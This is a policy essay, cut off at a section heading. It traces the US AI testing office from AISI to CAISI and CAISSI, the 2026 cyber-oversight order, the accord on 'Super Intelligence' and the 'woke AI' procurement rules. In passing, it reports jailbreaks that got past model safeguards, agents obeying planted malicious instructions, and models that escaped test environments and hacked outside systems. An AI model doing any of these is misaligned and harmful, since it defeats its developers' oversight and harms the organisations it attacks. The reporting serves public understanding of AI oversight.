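In Executive Order 14110, Biden gave the Commerce Department work on testing and standards. Two days later, the department announced an institute within NIST to support that work, according to its *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The order does not mention the institute, although a common account, repeated in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), is that the order created it.

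Trump's revocation of the order therefore did not close the institute. Howard Lutnick, his commerce secretary, could keep it, change it or shut it down. No statute prevented this, because the 2024 bill to authorize the institute had never reached a Senate vote.

On paper, AISI covered both halves of Biden's definition of safety, but the tests it ran on new models were much narrower. Commerce wanted it to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers a place to study AI's risks. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists privacy and reducing algorithmic discrimination among the institute's goals.

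### Testing a model before release

In August 2024 AISI signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release," as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not cover every leading developer and did not provide for making the results public.

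In pre-deployment testing, government staff use a model before customers can. They give it tasks that would be dangerous if it did them for malicious users, compare its performance with that of older models, and try to get around its safeguards. They share the results with the company, which can fix problems before release.

AISI published two such tests with its British counterpart in late 2024. The first, on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. The second, on OpenAI's o1, covered the same subjects except safeguards, and neither test covered bias or misinformation.

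Companies run similar tests themselves, but the government knows things they don't. In Gold's August 2026 CNN article, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out that a company can't easily measure whether its model knows classified information and might leak it. AISI set up a taskforce in November 2024 to bring in this kind of expertise. Its first members came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the nuclear laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and elsewhere, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

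### New instructions for outside researchers

AISI also had a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits that helped with research. In early March 2025, NIST sent them a revised cooperation agreement. Will Knight reported in Wired's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models* (2025) that the new version dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members. NIST instead asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness," which is close to the wording of Trump's January order.

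The earlier agreement had encouraged research into models that discriminate by sex, race, age or wealth. NIST removed that passage, along with work on labeling synthetic content and tracing its origin. These cuts match the Republican objections of 2024. Removing "AI safety" went further, because the term also covered the tests for weapons and cyberattacks that Cruz's committee had been willing to support. These instructions were for outside partners, so they do not show that the institute's own staff changed what they tested.

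### What Lutnick kept, added and dropped

Lutnick announced the first new name on June 3, 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He gave no example. The institute had no power to regulate anyone, and its published tests did not deal with speech. His complaint about "national security" is also odd because he promised in the same statement that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards."

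The statement lists six duties. The table compares them with what AISI was set up to do or was already doing. "Dropped" means a duty is missing from Lutnick's list.

| Duty | Under AISI | Under CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements with AI companies | Yes | Kept |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Yes | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Joint testing with other agencies | Yes | Kept |
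| Guidelines and voluntary standards | For safety and security | Kept for security |
| Comparing American and foreign AI | Not in the founding announcement | Added |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Not in the founding announcement | Added |
| Work with other countries | Align methods with allied institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign rules and make American standards dominant |
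| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Dropped |
| Reducing algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Privacy-preserving AI | Yes | Dropped |

Lutnick kept most of the work on catastrophic risks and dropped the work on discrimination and speech harms. OMB had made much the same division two months earlier in its rules for agencies.

The main exception is loss of control, which Biden's order had covered. Lutnick did not mention it, and the phrase "demonstrable risks" recalls Cruz's complaint that the existential dangers were all theoretical. But CAISI was still to search adversaries' systems for "covert, malicious behavior." Finding hidden behavior takes much the same skills in a Chinese model as in an American one, so the staff could keep working on the problem. Lutnick, however, presented such behavior as something foreigners do to Americans. In July 2026 OpenAI, an American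 company, disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another organization.

Commentators disagreed over how much the renaming meant. Carvao (2025) thought it marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competition. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* expected testing and guidance to continue under a lighter approach to regulation. Nextgov's prediction about testing held up better over the next year. By May 2026 the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies, and in July Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that tests of frontier models were continuing as before. The office still had a "head of AI safety," Paul Christiano, a year after Lutnick removed "safety" from its name.

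### What the office published

Carvao's case was stronger on publications. AISI's two 2024 reports were about American models, while CAISI's best-known reports were about Chinese ones. In September 2025 and May 2026, CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the first, it found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

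That last finding came from political testing of the kind Republicans had feared in 2024, although the models were foreign. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results where appropriate, as quoted in Khanna (2026). The results are useful to anyone choosing a model or worried about censorship. But Lutnick had also told CAISI to assess the state of international AI competition and promote American standards, so a Chinese developer could reasonably question whether CAISI was a neutral judge. CAISI can best address that doubt by publishing its methods along with the scores.

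### The spring of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to be released publicly. The White House began to rethink its "hard line" against measures it had "once shrugged off," according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). This shift should have helped CAISI, which announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. Commerce said it had also renegotiated the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives. Five major American developers were now taking part, up from two under Biden.

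CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later. Gold's sources say the White House asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

CAISI was by then on its second director in two weeks. Commerce had first chosen Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. According to Transformer, the White House removed him after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Commerce told the conservative Daily Signal that it had simply decided on someone else while Burns was completing his paperwork (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Either way, the administration passed over an AI specialist for Chris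 Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks" but had not done so by November.

### The oversight order of June 2026

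Trump signed the expected order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never uses the word "safety," but it addresses a problem that Biden's order had covered. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

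Developers of those models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license or approval. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. That draft had also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. In the final version, the lead agencies consult him through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI, the government's main office for testing AI.

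Biden used computing power to decide which models to ask about, while Trump used what a model can do. Trump's measure is better if the tests are good, since computing power can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. But his system is voluntary and covers only cyberattacks, so it is weaker and narrower than Biden's reporting duty.

The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a shift from "AI safety," which includes aligning AI with human values, to "AI security," which includes protecting AI from cyberattacks. That description fits the vocabulary better than the tests, because the NSA is supposed to measure what a model could do to other people's computers, which Biden's order had put under "safety and security."

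It is also doubtful whether the chosen agencies can do the job. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

### Why the reports stopped

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the article, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The officials worried that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

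One reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a report explaining exactly how a model breaks into a network may help the next attacker. Semafor argued that early access could also give the government a head start in offensive and defensive hacking, which it would want to keep private. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, replied that keeping the new framework behind closed doors invited public distrust and cronyism. It asked how people would know that an approved model had no serious problem with alignment or loss of control.

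The pause was partial. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. So the office could warn the public about a model's hacking abilities when it was allowed to. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Secrecy is much harder to justify for those findings, because they don't help hackers.

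Members of both parties objected. Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. Seven weeks earlier, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, had asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." He praised the office for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models and helping American companies avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms." On this evidence, the office's public testing had not become a Democratic cause, at least when a senator could present it as competition with China.

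The pause would have mattered less if CAISI had influence inside the government. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, a step beyond anything Biden's reporting rules had allowed. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the model days beforehand, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Senior White House officials, cabinet secretaries and business leaders were competing to influence Trump. Transformer has some sympathy for CAISI because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, but Gold also describes a power struggle over who should oversee AI.

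### A very small office

CAISI had a staff of about 30 in August 2026. Reports of its budget differ because they count different funding sources. Congress appropriates $10 million a year. According to Transformer, CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund, which brings the total for 2026 to about $15 million.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the $10 million is about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's $15 million. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets, about $80 million and just under $90 million.

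Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by British testers and none found by CAISI. This may exaggerate the gap, because CAISI was under orders to stay quiet. But CAISI had a third of the British team's staff and a sixth of its money, so it would find fewer problems regardless of its name.

### "Super Intelligence"

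On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI." *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) quotes the order as saying that officials "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. The order gives them no deadline and does not require changes to documents already issued. It also keeps the current legal definition of artificial intelligence until Congress adopts another. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition.

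NIST retitled its main web page on AI the next day. By October 12 the testing office was using the name CAISSI, which keeps the words "innovation" and "standards" from the previous name. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some other agencies were still writing "AI" in December, although Trump had called people who refused the new term "the enemy."

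The order shows how far a president can change the government's vocabulary without changing what it refers to. It also makes a useful word less precise. "Superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, which is what many people who worry about loss of control have in mind. A federal official who wants to warn about such a system now has to use a word that also covers spam filters. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI program to match. But Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* makes a sensible distinction that the government's usage does not, reserving the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts.

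Trump used the new term to express caution as well as to boast. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on December 4, adding that people had to be a little careful.

### The White House accord

On the day he signed the vocabulary order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It followed a summer in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies are supposed to set up:

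1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

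The first layer treats an American model that acts against its developer's wishes as a danger in its own right, one that Lutnick had left out in 2025. It does not cover discrimination or misinformation, at least in Mascellino's summary. The accord is therefore closer to the narrow sense of AI safety than the July 2023 commitments, which included bias.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start," while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, sitting next to Trump, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Nineteen months after Vance's remark in Paris about hand-wringing, people could evidently discuss safety at the White House again if they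 did not propose regulation.

In early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. On December 3 the White House gave them until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before anyone has settled what they should check. Companies hire their own financial auditors too, but the law sets the standards for those audits and punishes false reports. A government tester that the companies don't pay would be a useful check on the auditors, and CAISSI is the obvious candidate.

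### Did the new wording protect the office?

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the office. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the office had been asked to report to the White House informally.

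One view is that the renaming saved the testing. After Cruz's attacks in 2024, an office with "safety" in its name was an easy target in early 2025. Lutnick recast it as an office for standards, innovation and competition with China, which Republicans could support, and it kept testing for much the same weapons and cyberattack risks. The later growth in agreements and partner agencies fits this view. But security agencies already worked with the office, and OpenAI publicly asked for it to be strengthened, so it might have survived as the AI Safety Institute, though probably with more trouble.

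Contrary to the other view, the new wording does not seem to have ended the office's independence. The gag, the dismissal and the move toward the White House all came roughly a year after the renaming, when Mythos had made the tests important enough to fight over. AISI was also never legally independent. Its director worked for the commerce secretary, who worked for the president, so Biden could have stopped its reports as easily as Trump did.

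The wording may still have done some harm, because people expect different things of safety and security. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. People don't expect the NSA to publish its test results. Once officials describe a test as a national security matter, it seems natural to classify it and give it to an intelligence agency. AISI had already put national security in the name of its own taskforce in 2024, before Lutnick, but he left the office with no other reason for testing.

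Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the office prominence and money. That is plausible, since its findings had little influence on the decision about Mythos. But Cairncross, one of its new managers, was among the officials who stopped its reports. If CAISSI finds a serious flaw in a model that the White House wants released, its staff will have to tell people who may not want to hear it, and the public may have no way of knowing.

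A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the office's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. An Appropriations Committee limit kept the sponsors from proposing more. A statute would make the office harder to close or redirect, but it would protect the office's findings only if it also required their publication.

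## The "woke AI" order and its purchasing rules

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick took "safety" out of the testing office's name, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," on which language models the government may buy. "Woke" began as Black American slang for being alert to racial injustice, but by 2025 it was mostly a conservative insult for progressive views on race and gender, so the title was politically coded. The officials who turned the order into contracts used less and less of the order's political language, and by October 2026 the government's main purchasing agency had dropped most of it.

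### What the order requires

In the order's opening section, published in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies that can distort AI. He gave DEI four meanings in AI:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how a model's output represents race or sex
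- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism," unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

Most people would object to a model that distorts facts or discriminates, but the third item names ideas rather than errors. Psychologists study unconscious bias, and a model that explains their findings has arguably incorporated the concept. Trump did not specify whether explaining a concept counts as incorporating it. He also wrote that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI," using "existential" about as loosely as Harris had in London.

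He gave three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of Vikings, a pope and the American founders when asked for pictures of them, which matches what Google's Gemini did in early 2024. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples involve images, but the order covers only large language models (LLMs), which it defines by their ability to answer in ordinary language.

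Agencies may buy only LLMs that developers built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

1. **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
2. **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI." Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

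The second principle is narrower than its name suggests, because the words "manipulate" and "intentionally" refer to what developers do on purpose. A slant that a model picked up unnoticed from its training text might not violate it. Trump also told OMB to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. An openly partisan model might therefore meet the transparency requirement, but it could hardly be the "nonpartisan tool" that the principle also requires.

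If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay for taking the model out of service. In the order, which does not contain the word "safety," Trump told OMB to allow for technical limitations and make exceptions for national security systems.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan the same day. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. Cruz had told the attorney general that "safety" really meant almost exactly these three subjects. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The plan's drafters may have been thinking of NIST's 2024 companion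 guide on generative AI, which does mention it.

The plan also supported a good deal of work on catastrophic risks. It called the inner workings of frontier models "poorly understood" and said that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The White House proposed a program, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, to study interpretability (how a model arrives at its output), ways of controlling AI systems, and robustness against inputs that attackers design to make a model fail. NIST would write guidelines to help agencies run their own tests.

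According to CSET's summary, the plan also called for CAISI to work with developers to test their frontier models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, much as the Biden administration had planned.

The inclusion of control was notable because Lutnick had left loss of control off CAISI's list of duties in June. The White House justified the research by saying that the military can't rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake. Researchers who worry about AI escaping human control need much of the same research, though for a different reason.

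Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thought many of the plan's provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus, but it feared that the rule about buying only "objective" models would deepen partisan divides and alienate Democrats concerned about misinformation and bias. CSET noted that the plan only made proposals. The purchasing rule, however, became an executive order the day the plan was published.

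The plan also shows a technical problem with the order. If engineers often can't explain why a model produced an output, they can't guarantee that every output will be neutral.

### What OMB told agencies to ask for

Trump gave OMB 120 days, until November 20, to explain how agencies should apply the principles. OMB's director, Vought, issued the guidance on December 11 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). He left "woke" out of the title and quoted the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI."

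Under the memo, agencies must ask any vendor of an LLM for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes what people may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests
- tutorials or other guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

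These requests are easy to meet, since large developers already publish most of this material. Companies also usually use model and system cards to report on dangerous capabilities, so the order against "woke AI" made ordinary safety documents a condition of sale.

An agency that needs more, for example before it offers a chatbot to the public, can ask what instructions the system prompt contains for handling contested questions, what the filters block, whether the developer changed the model to comply with foreign regulations, and how the model did on tests of political bias. The agency can also ask about red-teaming for "bias in generated output." OMB had dropped its advice on red-teaming for discriminatory and misleading outputs eight months earlier, in April 2025, so the new memo partly restores it. The memo does not define bias, so an agency can ask about racial as well as political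 bias.

Vought discouraged agencies from demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, but only "where practicable." Agencies need not apply the rules to national security systems, though he encouraged them to do so where they can. Agencies also need not apply the rules to free open-source models, but should check such models before use. A contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration is exempt.

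The principles matter more for some purchases than others. For a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, Vought expected truth-seeking to be more relevant than neutrality. He also told agencies to take into account that companies reselling a model may know little about how the developer trained it.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it, but the order has no expiry date.

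### From principles to contracts

| Document | What it requires on neutrality | What a vendor risks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favor of "dogmas such as DEI," and no hidden partisan judgments | Decommissioning costs |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" | Termination for default |
| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | Nearly the order's wording, with DEI spelled out | Suspension, and reasonable decommissioning costs |
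| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default answers that do not favor or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint | Withheld payment, a poor performance record or termination |
| GSA's clause, October 2026 | Mostly removed, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Suspension at any time, and decommissioning costs up to 25% of the order |

According to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026), the General Services Administration (GSA) published its first draft on March 6, five days before OMB's deadline. The Energy Department's instructions to its contracting officers are dated May 8. The Pentagon sent out templates on October 20, more than seven months after the deadline. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but that each part of the department can adapt the wording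 to its own purchases.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) keeps older language about fairness and civil rights. Its definition of bias includes unfairness and refers to the government's duty "to serve all citizens equitably." The document requires officials to consider civil rights before they buy an AI system, and vendors to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias." OMB had removed demographic testing from its mandatory safeguards in April 2025, but thirteen months later the department included it in a contract clause while carrying out an order against DEI.

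That clause does not apply to the contracts under which outside organizations run the national laboratories, because the department had not yet worked out how to apply the rules to research.

GSA's draft mattered more because GSA buys on behalf of many agencies. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government the right to test models with its own benchmarks and keep the tests and methods secret, so a vendor could fail a test it was not allowed to see. The draft also barred models from refusing government requests on the basis of a vendor's own policies. GSA later removed a related requirement that models produce outputs for "all lawful purposes." That requirement was also an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials called the company "woke."

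GSA received more than 75 comments on a revised draft in the summer of 2026. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that some of the main objections came from companies that sell other developers' models. Palantir, whose platform offers such models, called it "irrational" to hold a provider responsible for everything a third party's model does, and wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. A contractors' coalition wrote that its members could not generally guarantee a model's neutrality. Nvidia was more worried that the rule would shut out open models, whose publishers may have no dealings with the government.

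GSA gave way on much of this. The clause that became mandatory for new contracts on October 19 applies only when the government is buying AI, and it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factually and indicate uncertainty. A vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at $500,000 on a $2 million order.

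Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to the changes with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). She thought they showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and as a contract term. GSA kept part of the requirement because the order still binds the agency. Vendors must supply, on request, documents tied to the principles, and the government can suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

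### One question put to a model

A single question shows why contract writers had so much trouble. Suppose an employee of the housing department asks a model why American lenders reject black mortgage applicants more often than white ones. The employee has not mentioned racism or asked for an opinion. Here are three possible answers:

- **Answer A** explains differences in income, debt and credit history.
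- **Answer B** adds that federal officials in the 1930s marked many black neighborhoods as bad risks for loans, which kept families from building wealth that their children could have used for a down payment.
- **Answer C** includes all of this and concludes that American lending is systemically racist.

A reviewer from either party could probably see that answer C takes a side. Answers A and B are harder to judge. Historians have thoroughly documented the policy in answer B, so the truth-seeking principle favors including it. But the policy is also a standard example of what scholars call systemic racism, which the order classes as DEI. A conservative reviewer might find A neutral and B slanted, while a civil rights lawyer might find A slanted because it leaves out a cause. The order requires vendors to be accurate and neutral, but doesn't explain what to do when people disagree about which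 accurate facts belong in a neutral answer.

Testing does not resolve the disagreement. One method in OMB's memo uses pairs of mirror-image prompts, such as "make the best case that discrimination explains the gap" and "make the best case that finances explain the gap." The tester runs each prompt many times, because a model's answers vary, and compares how often the model refuses, how much it writes and how many warnings it adds.

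A model that refuses one request and answers the other has a problem worth fixing. The image model that celebrated every race except white people would fail a test like this. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Suppose a model adds a warning to 60% of its answers about discrimination and 30% of its answers about finances. This is evidence of bias only if the two arguments are equally strong. If the argument about discrimination is weaker, the extra warnings are justified. To score the test, someone has to judge how strong each argument is, which people already disagree about.

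CAISI avoided some of this difficulty when it compared how often DeepSeek's models and American ones repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Someone first had to decide which narratives were misleading. That is manageable when the narratives come from a foreign government, but Republicans and Democrats would not agree on a similar list about mortgage lending. The comparison also shows only that DeepSeek's models were more slanted than the American ones on those subjects, not that the American models were neutral.

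The Energy Department's clause is especially hard to satisfy because it applies to the effects of a model's answers, whatever the vendor intended. The model's default answers must not disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint," but a correct answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages the viewpoint that they do. A sensible contracting officer would overlook such a case, but the vendor has to rely on the officer's judgment.

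### The case for the order

Taxpayers of every party pay for the government's AI, and some of it will answer the public on the government's behalf. Agencies are increasingly using LLMs, according to Lawfare, which cites the Government Accountability Office. A veteran who asks a government chatbot about benefits should not get a political lecture from either party. People dealing with a federal agency often can't switch to another chatbot, as a private customer can if they dislike a company's politics.

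The Gemini failures were also real. The Founding Fathers were white men, and Gemini's pictures verifiably showed otherwise. The errors occurred because Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without making exceptions for historical subjects. Google paused the feature within weeks, which suggests that public embarrassment can also make a company act. Still, a buyer is entitled to ask about a known type of fault before paying.

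The strongest part of the order is its preference for disclosure. Users can't see a system prompt, and a company that quietly tells its model to favor one side of an argument can influence many people. Officials can ask for those instructions without deciding which side is right. Even some critics accept the aim of testing models for bias. "I think we very much do want to evaluate them for bias," Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will.

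The Biden administration had also used purchasing to influence what models produce, through red-teaming advice that OMB later dropped. Supporters of that advice can object to Trump's particular conditions, but they would find it harder to argue that the government shouldn't set conditions on the models it buys.

### The case against it

Critics mainly object that the terms are unclear. EPIC (2026) and three other groups asked GSA in August to drop the principles because the agency had not explained how developers should implement or measure "historical accuracy," "scientific inquiry" or "objectivity." If the government both interprets vague terms and writes the test, it can find a model noncompliant for reasons the vendor could not have predicted. McSherry worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could become a pretext for dropping vendors whose content officials dislike.

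This could affect what models tell people even if no official ever makes a threat. A vendor that isn't sure whether answer B is acceptable can train its model to give answer A at no loss to itself, whereas including the history of lending might lose it a contract. The user would have no way of knowing that something was missing. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning." The concern is reasonable, since several of the concepts the order treats as suspect are ways of describing racial discrimination.

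Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final GSA clause would have "significantly fewer harmful effects" than the drafts, but he still saw a little room for an official to coerce a vendor. His assessment of the clause seems fair, though the underlying order has not changed.

### The government as buyer and as regulator

In December 2024, the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff warned about "censored AI," in which developers slant a model's answers. Trump's order raises a similar concern, because vendors can lose money if their models' answers don't meet its requirements. The Biden-era guide to misinformation that Republicans criticized was voluntary.

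The order's defenders can reply that Trump was acting as a customer rather than a regulator. A company can still sell a progressive chatbot to the public even if the government refuses to buy it. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, and OMB's memo does not apply to regulations on private AI.

The distinction is weaker in practice because developers often sell the same model to everyone. One cheap solution, which OMB's memo mentions, is to add custom instructions to the base model for a particular customer. If that is enough, the government gets the product it wants and other users are unaffected. But if the supposed bias comes from training, a company may find it cheaper to retrain one model for everyone than to maintain two, and the federal contract would then shape the answers other users get.

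The Supreme Court has made a similar distinction for groups that receive federal money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a requirement that organizations fighting HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government can decide what it pays for but cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the program. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a trash hauler who had criticized the county board, it held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech.

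By this reasoning, the government can probably require neutral answers from a chatbot it pays for. Its legal position would be much weaker if it canceled a contract because it disliked what the company's public chatbot told other people. The order's wording comes closer to allowing this than it needs to, because it covers how companies develop models as well as what they deliver. A company that sued would also have to persuade a court that a model's output, or the company's choices in training it, counts as protected speech.

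On its face, the order does not censor what Americans can get from AI. But it has officials judge political content in models, which Republicans opposed under Biden, and it adds a penalty that Biden's guide did not have. GSA's final clause reduces the danger but leaves "unsolicited ideological content" undefined. A future Democratic administration could decide that the phrase covers a model's output casting doubt on climate change, and suspend the model without rewriting the clause.

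## The vote on state AI laws and how far the party split reached

On July 1, 2025, three weeks before Trump signed the "woke AI" order, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from his budget bill. The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Republicans wrote it, and other Republicans did much to defeat it. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that limits on AI had become a Democratic cause, although the vote count overstates how many Republicans objected to the moratorium.

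### How the moratorium got into the budget bill

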